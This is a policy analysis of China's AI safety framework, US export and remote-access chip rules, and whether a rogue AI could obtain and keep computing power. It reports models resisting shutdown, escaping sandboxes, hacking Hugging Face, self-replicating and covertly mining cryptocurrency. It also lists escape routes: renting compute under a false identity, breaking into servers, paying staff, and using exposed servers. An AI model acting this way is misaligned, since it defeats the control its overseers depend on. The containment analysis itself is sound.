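China's most detailed official thinking about rogue AI is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not binding. It comes from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. The first version, from 2024, mentioned AI escaping human control as an extreme scenario. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more of a declaration than a plan.

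Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance (China Daily, 2025). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer of the Carnegie Endowment found growing concern about loss of control and about abuse of models that anyone can download. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, this version also gave specific technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life.

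TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced it in September 2026 and is more specific about the danger:

- **Loss of control.** Models may obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, deceive their evaluators and hide their abilities. The preface adds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that its development might outrun human control.
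- **Shutdown.** Some models reportedly refused to stop when told to, and edited or disabled the script that would have shut them down. TC260 considers this a challenge to people's ability to interrupt AI systems.
- **Escape.** Some models reportedly broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their test scores.
- **Computing power.** Flaws in chips, scheduling platforms or the networks between data centres could let someone steal weights or hijack a training run. Security problems could also spread from one pool of computing power to another.

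A national computing network would increase the last of these risks. Outlook India reports that China's framework recognises that an advanced AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, but the outlet doesn't say which version of the framework it means.

Under an appendix on agents, organisations should give each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and have a person approve risky actions, according to a Korean analysis in OhmyNews. When they retire an agent, they should withdraw its credentials and remove any processes still running. This would be good practice against an escape, but it assumes the organisation knows about every copy of the agent.

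The framework may have more force than its status suggests. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A Chinese company that depends on its regulators' goodwill has good reason to follow the framework, but outsiders can't easily tell how closely companies follow it.

Loss of control is also only one of many topics in the framework. OhmyNews notes that it covers illegal content that threatens ideological security, damage to cultural diversity, and limits on carbon emissions. The framework treats foreign export controls as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software.

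### Frontier-safety policies of Chinese developers

Leading Western developers publish policies listing which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025, none of them from mainland China. Twenty companies had promised to write one under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and companies launched at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Zhipu, a Chinese developer now also known as Z.ai, was one of the original signatories.

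Research institutes have done more. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory tested models for risks including self-replication and deception. Most stayed below the yellow line for both, although some reasoning models crossed it. Those models are now more than a year old, so the results give little reassurance about current ones.

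Concordia AI also monitors models as they come out. In July 2026 it reported on 47 leading models from around the world and warned that AI had begun to improve itself in ways that could lead to unexpected behaviour, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026). The same article says incidents such as agents secretly using company servers to mine cryptocurrency had become fairly common since the start of the year. These incidents are small versions of the problem this monitoring is meant to catch. But Concordia AI can only warn a company, not make it change or withdraw a model.

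### How Western thresholds compare

The European Union and California use training compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. China's draft export list uses the same kind of threshold for a different purpose.

| Place | Training compute | H100s needed for a three-month run | What the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | Notifying the EU, assessing and reducing serious risks |
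| California | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | Reporting critical safety incidents |
| China (draft) | 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | A licence to export the technology |

The chip numbers assume that an H100 runs at 40% of its maximum 16-bit speed, which is typical of large training runs. On the same assumption, Huawei's site at Horinger could reach 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. A Chinese company that did this would have no duty under the draft until it wanted to send the technology abroad.

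EU law gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the threshold or clearly will. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report loss of control within 15 days if it causes death or injury, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of either. They must also report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The largest developers must also summarize for the state the risks from using their models internally. China's 2023 measures don't cover internal use.

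Western rules have large gaps of their own. Neither the EU nor California has a general requirement for developers of the most capable models to have an off switch. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required one, but the governor vetoed it. Chinese network operators also have to report serious cyberattacks much sooner than Californian developers have to report most safety incidents.

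### Is China's computing power unregulated?

Chinese law does regulate AI computing power, despite the common claim that it doesn't. The owner of a data centre must secure it, keep logs and report serious incidents, and must know who its customers are if it rents out chips. Regulators can inspect data centres and fine their owners. A more defensible criticism is that these rules mostly protect against hackers, leaks and forbidden content, and that a dangerous AI could run on the machines without breaking the rules.

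Enforcement supports this narrower claim. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes stricter enforcement in 2026 mainly to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular industries. Regulators who spend their time checking labels are unlikely to discover that an unreleased model has copied itself to another server.

The case for optimism depends on what Beijing could do once it knew about a rogue AI. The Cybersecurity Law allows the authorities to restrict communications in a particular area during a major security emergency, with the State Council's approval. The state owns many data centres, and private companies rarely defy an instruction from the Cyberspace Administration of China. American officials would more often need to find a specific legal power, and might have to defend its use in court. The Chinese state is therefore probably better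 placed than most Western governments to stop an AI whose location is known.

That advantage is much smaller if the warning comes late. Engineers at the company that developed the AI or owns the servers are the most likely to notice an escape, but they may hesitate to report something that could embarrass their employer. California protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. A Chinese rule specifically requiring developers to report a loss of control, including during internal testing, would probably help containment more than further shutdown powers.

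Officials seem to recognise part of the problem. Wang Lihong of the CAC warned on 1 September 2026 about models that escape from test environments and attack real systems, according to Outlook India. Later that month the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for closer supervision of computing infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA* (2026). He didn't say whether this supervision should cover what the chips are running.

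## What can the United States still control?

The United States' control over an AI chip depends mainly on where the chip is. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, can refuse to let new chips go to China. It has some power over chips in other countries, including those that Chinese companies rent, but almost none over chips already in China.

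| Where the chip is | Approximate quantity | What American officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting export to China | 880,000 chips approved from December 2025 to May 2026 | Refuse a licence or attach conditions |
| Outside China, rented by Chinese companies | 1.03 million H100e | Require licences from chip sellers and data centre operators |
| Inside China | 1.8 to 2.0 million H100e | Prosecute smugglers, block future sales |

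### New chips for China: the H200 in 2026

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse such exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, allowed case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained banned.

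The licences allowed Nvidia to ship at most half as many H200s to China as it shipped to customers in the United States, and a US laboratory had to test the chips first (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). Buyers also had to screen their own users to keep banned organisations from using the chips remotely, according to the Federal Register. American officials would find it hard to check this screening inside a Chinese data centre.

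Ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, got American approval to buy AI chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. The total would be at most a million, which is consistent with the roughly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that American officials had approved by May.

Few of the Nvidia H200s arrived, because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first shipments in August, after Beijing began to issue import licences case by case. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Much of it went to Hong Kong, which can't supply the power to run the chips, according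 to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

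Kress also said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips to China in the three months to 25 October. At the H100's 2022 price of $34,000, that would be about 70,000 chips, which roughly fits several companies buying 10,000 each. But the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips would cost about $20 billion at that price. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the stockpile is smaller than reported.

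The halt doesn't seem to come from a new American ban. BIS (2026) announced new export rules two days earlier, but mentioned only remote access through data centres in third countries. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, confirms that BIS still refuses direct sales to China by default, with a limited case-by-case exception for lower-performance chips. This appears to be the exception that BIS made for the H200 in January. Nvidia may have stopped because of Beijing's import restrictions, or because of political pressure after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to a Chinese businesswoman.

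American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips stored there have already passed the licensing stage. Beijing alone now decides whether they enter the mainland.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million H100e outside China, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is more than a third of the AI computing power available to them. The largest known contributions come from Southeast Asia, where Tencent and Alibaba have projects and ByteDance uses a cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

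ChinaTalk calls this the most uncertain part of its count. It assigned a range to each known project, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres based on tender documents and news reports, and then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. It has especially little information about smaller cloud companies. ChinaTalk asked the four biggest American cloud providers how much of their computing serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

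The delay in sending data to and from China seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using these chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it would. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so it matters little that the engineers are in Beijing. Reuters reports that Chinese companies do rent computing power abroad for training. China's restrictions on sending data out of the country may be a bigger obstacle.

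A study described in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Blackwell chips. If the study is right, some Chinese developers have had access to better chips than they could legally buy. The patterns presumably can't show whether those chips were smuggled into China or rented in Malaysia.

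Renting was possible because American rules dealt mainly with shipments. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy Nvidia chips without a licence and rent them to a Chinese company that couldn't buy them itself.

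### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a company to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the company knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies if the centre's customers are from Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The rule classifies customers by where they or their ultimate parent have their headquarters, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese.

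The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the American measure of chip speed. An H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832. The number of H100s that reaches the limit is therefore:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out the equivalent for other chips:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
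|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low limit for companies that train large models. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese rentals is more than 1,300 times the limit. The limit is also less than half of what a customer could have bought each year without a licence under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration never enforced and has now repealed.

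BIS counts data centres as a single system if they share work and copy data between them, even if their only connection is digital. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by splitting 2,000 chips among four linked buildings. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators, since BIS counts each operator separately.

**Customer checks.** A chip seller must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The rule also applies when a permitted customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it.

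**Changes of use.** The rule can cover chips that are already installed. A separate article in the National Law Review (2026) explains that a data centre needs authorisation if it later provides more than the limit to Chinese companies, even if it bought its chips for another purpose.

Data centres that already exceeded the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The main threat is that they could lose access to new American chips.

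The United States now requires licences for all shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their purpose, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers these countries likely routes for smuggling. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need licences too, except for transactions among approved companies.

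The rule doesn't ban renting to Chinese companies. BIS will review each application, and the rule exempts computing power that a company uses only to recommend products or content. Chinese companies can also still rent chips inside the United States, because a chip that never leaves the country has not been exported. Those are the chips that American authorities can most easily inspect or shut down.

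### The dispute over legal authority

It is unclear whether BIS had the power to issue the whole rule. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology. Renting out computing power is a service, and BIS used to advise that it fell outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS itself supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it this authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law.

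BIS can reply that the rule regulates how companies use American chips after export, as BIS has long done for other purposes. This argument is stronger for sales of new chips than for existing rentals. WilmerHale notes that the rule orders data centres to get a licence within 90 days but doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

BIS also claims that part of the ban has applied since October 2023. Its rule from that month restricted exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, and BIS now says this covered data centres where a Chinese company rented more than half the computing power. It encourages companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The first National Law Review article mocks this reading because few companies could have known about it, and Morrison Foerster calls the claims about earlier deals contestable. Many foreign operators will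 probably comply anyway, because they could lose access to Nvidia chips long before a court settled the matter.

Enforcement of the rule restricting China's remote access to advanced chips may depend on politics. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions on the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed to avoid a clash with China. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule, according to *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026). A future trade deal could lead BIS to grant many licences.

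### Tracking or disabling chips already in China

To control a chip after it reaches China, the United States would need some mechanism in the chip itself. The simplest proposal is location verification. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key, so that no other machine can answer for it. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time puts an upper limit on the distance:

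maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow response is weaker evidence of location, because a congested network also causes delays. Location verification is therefore good at confirming that a chip is where it should be, but the owner of a smuggled chip would probably disconnect it.

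Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Reuters. The software is optional, so smugglers and their customers have no reason to install it. Nvidia opposes a law that would make tracking compulsory. One such bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification and make companies report diverted chips. In late November, Reuters reported that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill, which was expected to pass in December. Neither requirement would let anyone turn a chip off.

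A chip's maker could build in a command to disable it remotely, but an AI that controlled the server could block the command. An expiring licence would work better for containment. The chip would need a new signed code every few weeks and would slow down or stop without one, even if someone cut the network connection. But this would require hardware that the owner couldn't modify, and anyone who stole the signing key could keep the chips running or shut them all down.

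There is no public evidence that anyone can remotely disable the AI chips now in China. Nvidia denies that its chips contain a back door or a kill switch. Adding one later through a software update would need the cooperation of the chips' owners, and the United States has no say over updates to Huawei's chips.

China has already shown how it would react to such mechanisms. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, and referred to American proposals for tracking chips. If Congress required an off switch, Beijing would have a strong reason to refuse chips that contained it. An off switch would therefore be easier to introduce in data centres outside China, where the United States also has more leverage.

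### Would the rule notice a rogue AI?

BIS wrote the remote-access rule to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. The customer checks screen for people and companies in the restricted countries, but a rogue AI has no headquarters in any country. If it rented chips in Malaysia through a shell company registered in Ireland, and the listed owner appeared real, the checks would find no Chinese connection and no limit would apply.

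A careful data centre might still refuse such a customer. It has to find out who owns a company to rule out Chinese ownership, and a company with no traceable owner should look suspicious. But an AI would avoid these checks completely if it stole an approved customer's password or broke into the servers.

The limit wouldn't help much either. A very large model needs 13 H100s per copy, so 757 H100s could run 58 copies. A Chinese customer's account could therefore host dozens of copies of an escaped AI without anyone needing a licence. Training a large successor would take thousands of chips, so the limit would make it harder for the AI to do that through the account.

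The rule's records may be more useful than its limit. If investigators knew an escaped AI was using a particular data centre, they could ask the chip seller how the centre checks its customers. For American buyers in the five added countries, BIS will also have monthly reports of who received the chips and where the chips went. Today, BIS would have to collect much of this information during the emergency.

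American officials already have some ability to act in these countries. After Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, Commerce Department agents checked the company on site with Singaporean police, according to Tang. Such an inspection would be much harder to arrange in China. But officials had begun investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and they would have to act far faster against an AI that was copying itself.

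BIS could make the rule more useful for containment by requiring operators, as a condition of its licences, to keep an emergency contact on duty at all times and to disconnect a customer within an hour of a credible warning. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes duties to check customers and pass on warnings about licences, but no duty of this kind.

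### Do tighter controls put more chips out of reach?

Critics of export controls share Sastry and colleagues' worry that the controls push China towards hardware that Washington can't influence. Huang made a commercial version of this argument for months, saying that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the H200 sales in similar terms, saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

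This is a weak argument for selling chips to China if the goal is containment. An H200 in a Chinese data centre is under Chinese law, just like an Ascend, and the United States can't switch off either. Nvidia would still have some influence over software updates and repairs, but this wouldn't help in an emergency. More Nvidia chips in China might also make it easier for an AI from an American company to run there, because these chips run ordinary CUDA programs.

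Tighter controls are also unlikely to increase Chinese production much in the next year or two. Losing access to Nvidia would make Chinese companies want more Ascend chips, but it wouldn't give Huawei the scarce memory it needs to build them. In the longer run, higher demand could bring more investment in Chinese memory and chip factories. This drawback would appear mostly towards 2030, when China may be able to produce much more.

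Supporters of controls can point to the amount of computing power at stake. If Chinese companies lost all the computing power that ChinaTalk thinks they rent abroad, their total would fall from about 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million. Chinese chipmakers would need about 11 months to produce the lost amount at their 2026 rate, and most of that production was expected anyway, so it would not make up for the loss. The real loss will be smaller, because BIS will grant some licences and some rentals are below the limit. Still, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

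The critics have a better case about rented chips. A cluster in Johor is outside China, and if an American company operates it, the company is subject to American courts as well as Malaysian ones. Malaysia's government says it won't let anyone use the country to get around export controls, which suggests it would also take a warning about a rogue AI seriously. If the rule moves a Chinese company's work from Johor to Inner Mongolia, the United States loses what influence it had over the computers doing that work.

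The H200s in Hong Kong could make this happen quickly. Beijing has kept most of them out of the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips, but companies that lose their rented computing power will press Beijing to let the chips in. If all 600,000 entered the mainland, they would replace more than half of what Chinese companies rent abroad. China would have less total computing power than before the rule, but more of it would be inside the country, where only Chinese authorities could order a shutdown.

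## Could a rogue AI gain access to Chinese data centres?

No published source shows a rogue AI controlling computing power in China, but parts of such a takeover have happened separately. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and an Alibaba-linked team had earlier caught an agent using its own training chips to mine cryptocurrency. A capable AI could therefore probably get onto some machines in China, but it is much less certain that it could get thousands of chips and keep them.

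How easily a rogue AI could gain access depends on where it starts. An AI that escapes from a foreign company has to pass identity checks, pay for computing, get through network filters and evade the operators who monitor the machines. If it arises inside a Chinese company, it already has chips and faces only that company's own controls.

### Ways in from abroad

An AI from outside China could try at least four routes, and the barriers on most of them were designed with people in mind.

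| Way in | Main barriers | What the designers had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips under a false identity | Identity checks, payment | Fraudsters |
| Using machines it has broken into | Security software, monitoring by operators | Human hackers |
| Persuading or paying people | Company rules, criminal law | Dishonest or careless staff |
| Running as a model that people download | Very few | Not applicable |

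### Renting under a false identity

Chinese cloud companies must check who their customers are, and an AI has no legal identity to show them. The best evidence on whether an AI could get round these checks comes from RepliBench, a set of tests from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models. RepliBench covers four things an AI would need to do to spread by itself: obtain resources, copy its weights from the company that holds them, set up copies on new machines, and keep those copies running. In the first published results, from 2025, five leading models could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass know-your-customer checks.

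That barrier has probably weakened since. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, a summary of AISI's December 2025 report on AI trends, says AI models are getting better at passing identity checks in controlled tests. AISI simulates outside services such as cloud providers where it can, so these results don't show that an AI could pass a Chinese company's real check.

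Even a good identity check can only establish that an account belongs to a real person or company, not who is giving the commands. An AI that used a person or company as a front, as chip smugglers allegedly do, would look like any other customer.

The need to pay would limit how many chips an AI could rent more than whether it could rent any. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per H100, the 13 chips needed for one copy of a very large model would cost about $19,000 a month, and a thousand chips would cost about $1.5 million a month. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) points out that cryptocurrency gives agents a way to exchange funds and set up businesses. But China bans cryptocurrency trading, so an AI would probably need a person or company to turn its coins into money that a Chinese cloud company accepts. The chip shortage that already holds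 back Tencent would also make a large order hard to fill.

### Breaking in

The clearest evidence that AI agents can get into other people's computers is the attack on Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An unreleased research model, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

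OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's findings that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. METR is independent of OpenAI, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked it to look only at 7 to 13 July.

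The incident shows that an AI can break into a technology company's systems without anyone telling it to. But the agents were trying to find a way past a hacking test, not looking for somewhere to run copies of themselves, and the incident doesn't show that they could have kept control of the servers for long.

The Hugging Face incident also shows how easily people can miss the signs. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, which suggests that better monitoring was possible. But OpenAI reacted late even though it had the agents' full records. If a foreign AI broke into a Chinese data centre, the owner would have much less information, because they would see only the AI's traffic and the programs it ran.

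A second incident that month went better for the defenders. While AISI was testing seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks, some of the agents targeted real systems on the live internet. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action between 25 and 28 July. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. According to IT Brief UK, standard security practice, human judgement and caution about outside code prevented the worst outcomes, sometimes narrowly.

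Ordinary defences therefore stop some attacks by AI and miss others, and attackers are improving quickly. AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete alone was doubling every few months. In September, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

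China's national internet filter is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because it is mainly meant to keep people in China away from banned foreign websites. Many Chinese servers remain reachable from abroad, and the cluster at Shantou has to be, because it serves foreign customers. The filter might slow down a large transfer. At 100 megabits a second, a terabyte of weights would take about 22 hours to transfer. That gives an operator time to notice, but they would have to be looking for it, because a terabyte is a small amount of traffic for a big data centre.

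### AI servers that anyone can reach

A rogue AI could use some machines without breaking in. Ollama is a free program for running AI models on one's own hardware. By default, only the machine's owner can use it, but some owners change a setting and leave it open to the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. China had a little over 30% of them, more than any other country, according to The Hacker News (2026). That is at least 52,000 servers, about 30% of them in Beijing.

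The number of servers open at any one time is much smaller. More than a third appeared in the scans only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, later found a similar number, with a single search in April 2026 returning over 25,000 open servers. China and the United States had the most, followed by Germany with 3,550. The same search had found only 1,139 worldwide in September 2025. Better indexing by the search engine explains some of the rise, but insecurestack doubts that it explains all of it.

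Most of these machines are also too small to run a leading AI. The most common models on them have 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most are compressed to four bits per parameter. At that precision, a 14-billion-parameter model takes up about 7 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of the terabyte that the largest downloadable models need. A rogue AI could still use the small models already on these servers for simple work, while the owners paid for the electricity. SentinelLABS found about 5,000 capable servers worldwide, which were online 87% of the time on average.

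The surveys show that China has many carelessly run AI machines, and that finding whoever is responsible can be hard. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network behind 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. The surveys covered only Ollama servers, so they don't show how secure big clusters such as Horinger are.

### Persuading or paying people

A person with a legitimate account can get an AI past almost every technical barrier, and some of those people might not know they were helping an AI. In June 2026 China's cybersecurity emergency centre, CNCERT, warned about malicious add-ons for AI agents, called "skills", that trick users into running software that mines cryptocurrency. *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) describes a growing grey market for unregulated extensions. The criminals behind the malicious skills are presumably human, but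 an AI that could write convincing software might get computing power the same way.

Others might knowingly help for money. Chip smuggling has shown that some people in the industry will risk prison for a large enough payment. Criminal law deters many people from accepting such an offer, but it wouldn't deter the AI from making one. A technician who can quietly let an AI use a few idle servers probably can't hand over a thousand chips without colleagues noticing.

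### Models that people host themselves

An AI whose weights are public might not need to get into China, because people there may already be running it. SentinelLABS found that the model families Llama, from the American company Meta, Qwen2, from Alibaba, and Gemma2, from Google, led its rankings throughout. Their developers can't recall the copies, and identity checks don't help, because the customer is a real person who wants to run the model.

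The owner of a downloaded model decides what to ask it and can delete it, so the model isn't rogue just because it is running. The danger comes when the owner gives it tools and leaves it to work alone. Just over 48% of the open servers advertised that their models could use tools, for instance to run code or contact other systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their best models, so if one of these models went rogue, it would first have to copy its own weights out of the company. In AISI's 2025 tests, models managed this only against simple security.

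### Setting up a copy that lasts

An AI that has gained access to a machine still has to install itself there and keep running. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the first prominent claim that AI could do this, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai et al., 2024). They told two freely downloadable models to replicate themselves on a local machine, and counted a trial as successful only if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in 5 of 10.

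The researchers had made the task much easier than a real escape. The model's weights and the agent's code were already in a folder on the machine, which had enough chips to run two copies. Nobody tried to stop the model, and it didn't need to hide or pay for anything. In one failed trial, the agent suspected a conflict and shut down the program that ran its own model, which stopped the agent too. In an extra experiment, an agent copied itself before a shutdown, but only because the researchers had added code instructing it to.

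*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), a follow-up from Fudan, defends the approach by arguing that other evaluations test separate skills, while Fudan tested the whole task from start to finish. That's true, but that task was copying files and starting a program on a prepared machine. AISI tested more of the difficult steps and concluded in 2025 that the models it had tried posed no credible threat of self-replication. It also warned that passing every RepliBench task wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in the real world.

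In AISI's results from the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies of themselves on it and keep them running. AISI found that several of these abilities had improved, though only in simplified settings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes the gains in self-replication as fast.

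Those results are more than a year old, and the models have improved a lot since. Their main weakness in 2025 was persistence, which requires working for long stretches without a fatal mistake. According to AISI, leading models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time by late 2025, up from under 5% two years earlier, so it would be unwise to count on that weakness lasting. A copy on a Chinese machine would also have to work with whatever chips and software the machine had.

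### An AI that starts inside a Chinese company

An AI that arises in China can skip most of these steps, because its developer has already paid for the chips and installed the model on them. During training, developers often let an AI agent practise by running code on a real computer. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that should keep it away from other systems.

The best-known Chinese sandbox failure involved ROME, a coding agent based on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by ROME's developers, reports that while the agent was practising on tasks, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations coming from the training servers. These included probing of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

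The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside hacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team compared the alert times with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the relevant actions itself. In the most serious case, it had opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. It had also diverted some of the training chips to mining. Neither action was part of its instructions or necessary for its tasks.

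Two separate sets of records match, which is good evidence that the agent caused the traffic. But the evidence comes from the developers' own account, in about a page of a long technical report, and outsiders haven't been able to check the logs. The team doesn't say how many chips the agent used, how long the mining lasted, whether it earned anything or who controlled the outside address. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) says alarms went off and ROME was stopped, but the team describes repeated violations, which suggests that stopping it took more than one alert.

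The reason for the behaviour is also uncertain. The team calls it an "instrumental" side effect of training, and Semafor connects it to safety researchers' old worry that AI systems with almost any goal will find money and computing power useful. Mining brings in money, but nothing in the account shows that the agent planned to spend it. The agent may have imitated something in its training data, or followed instructions hidden in the code it was working on. The team later built tests with malicious files of that kind, but doesn't say that any were involved here.

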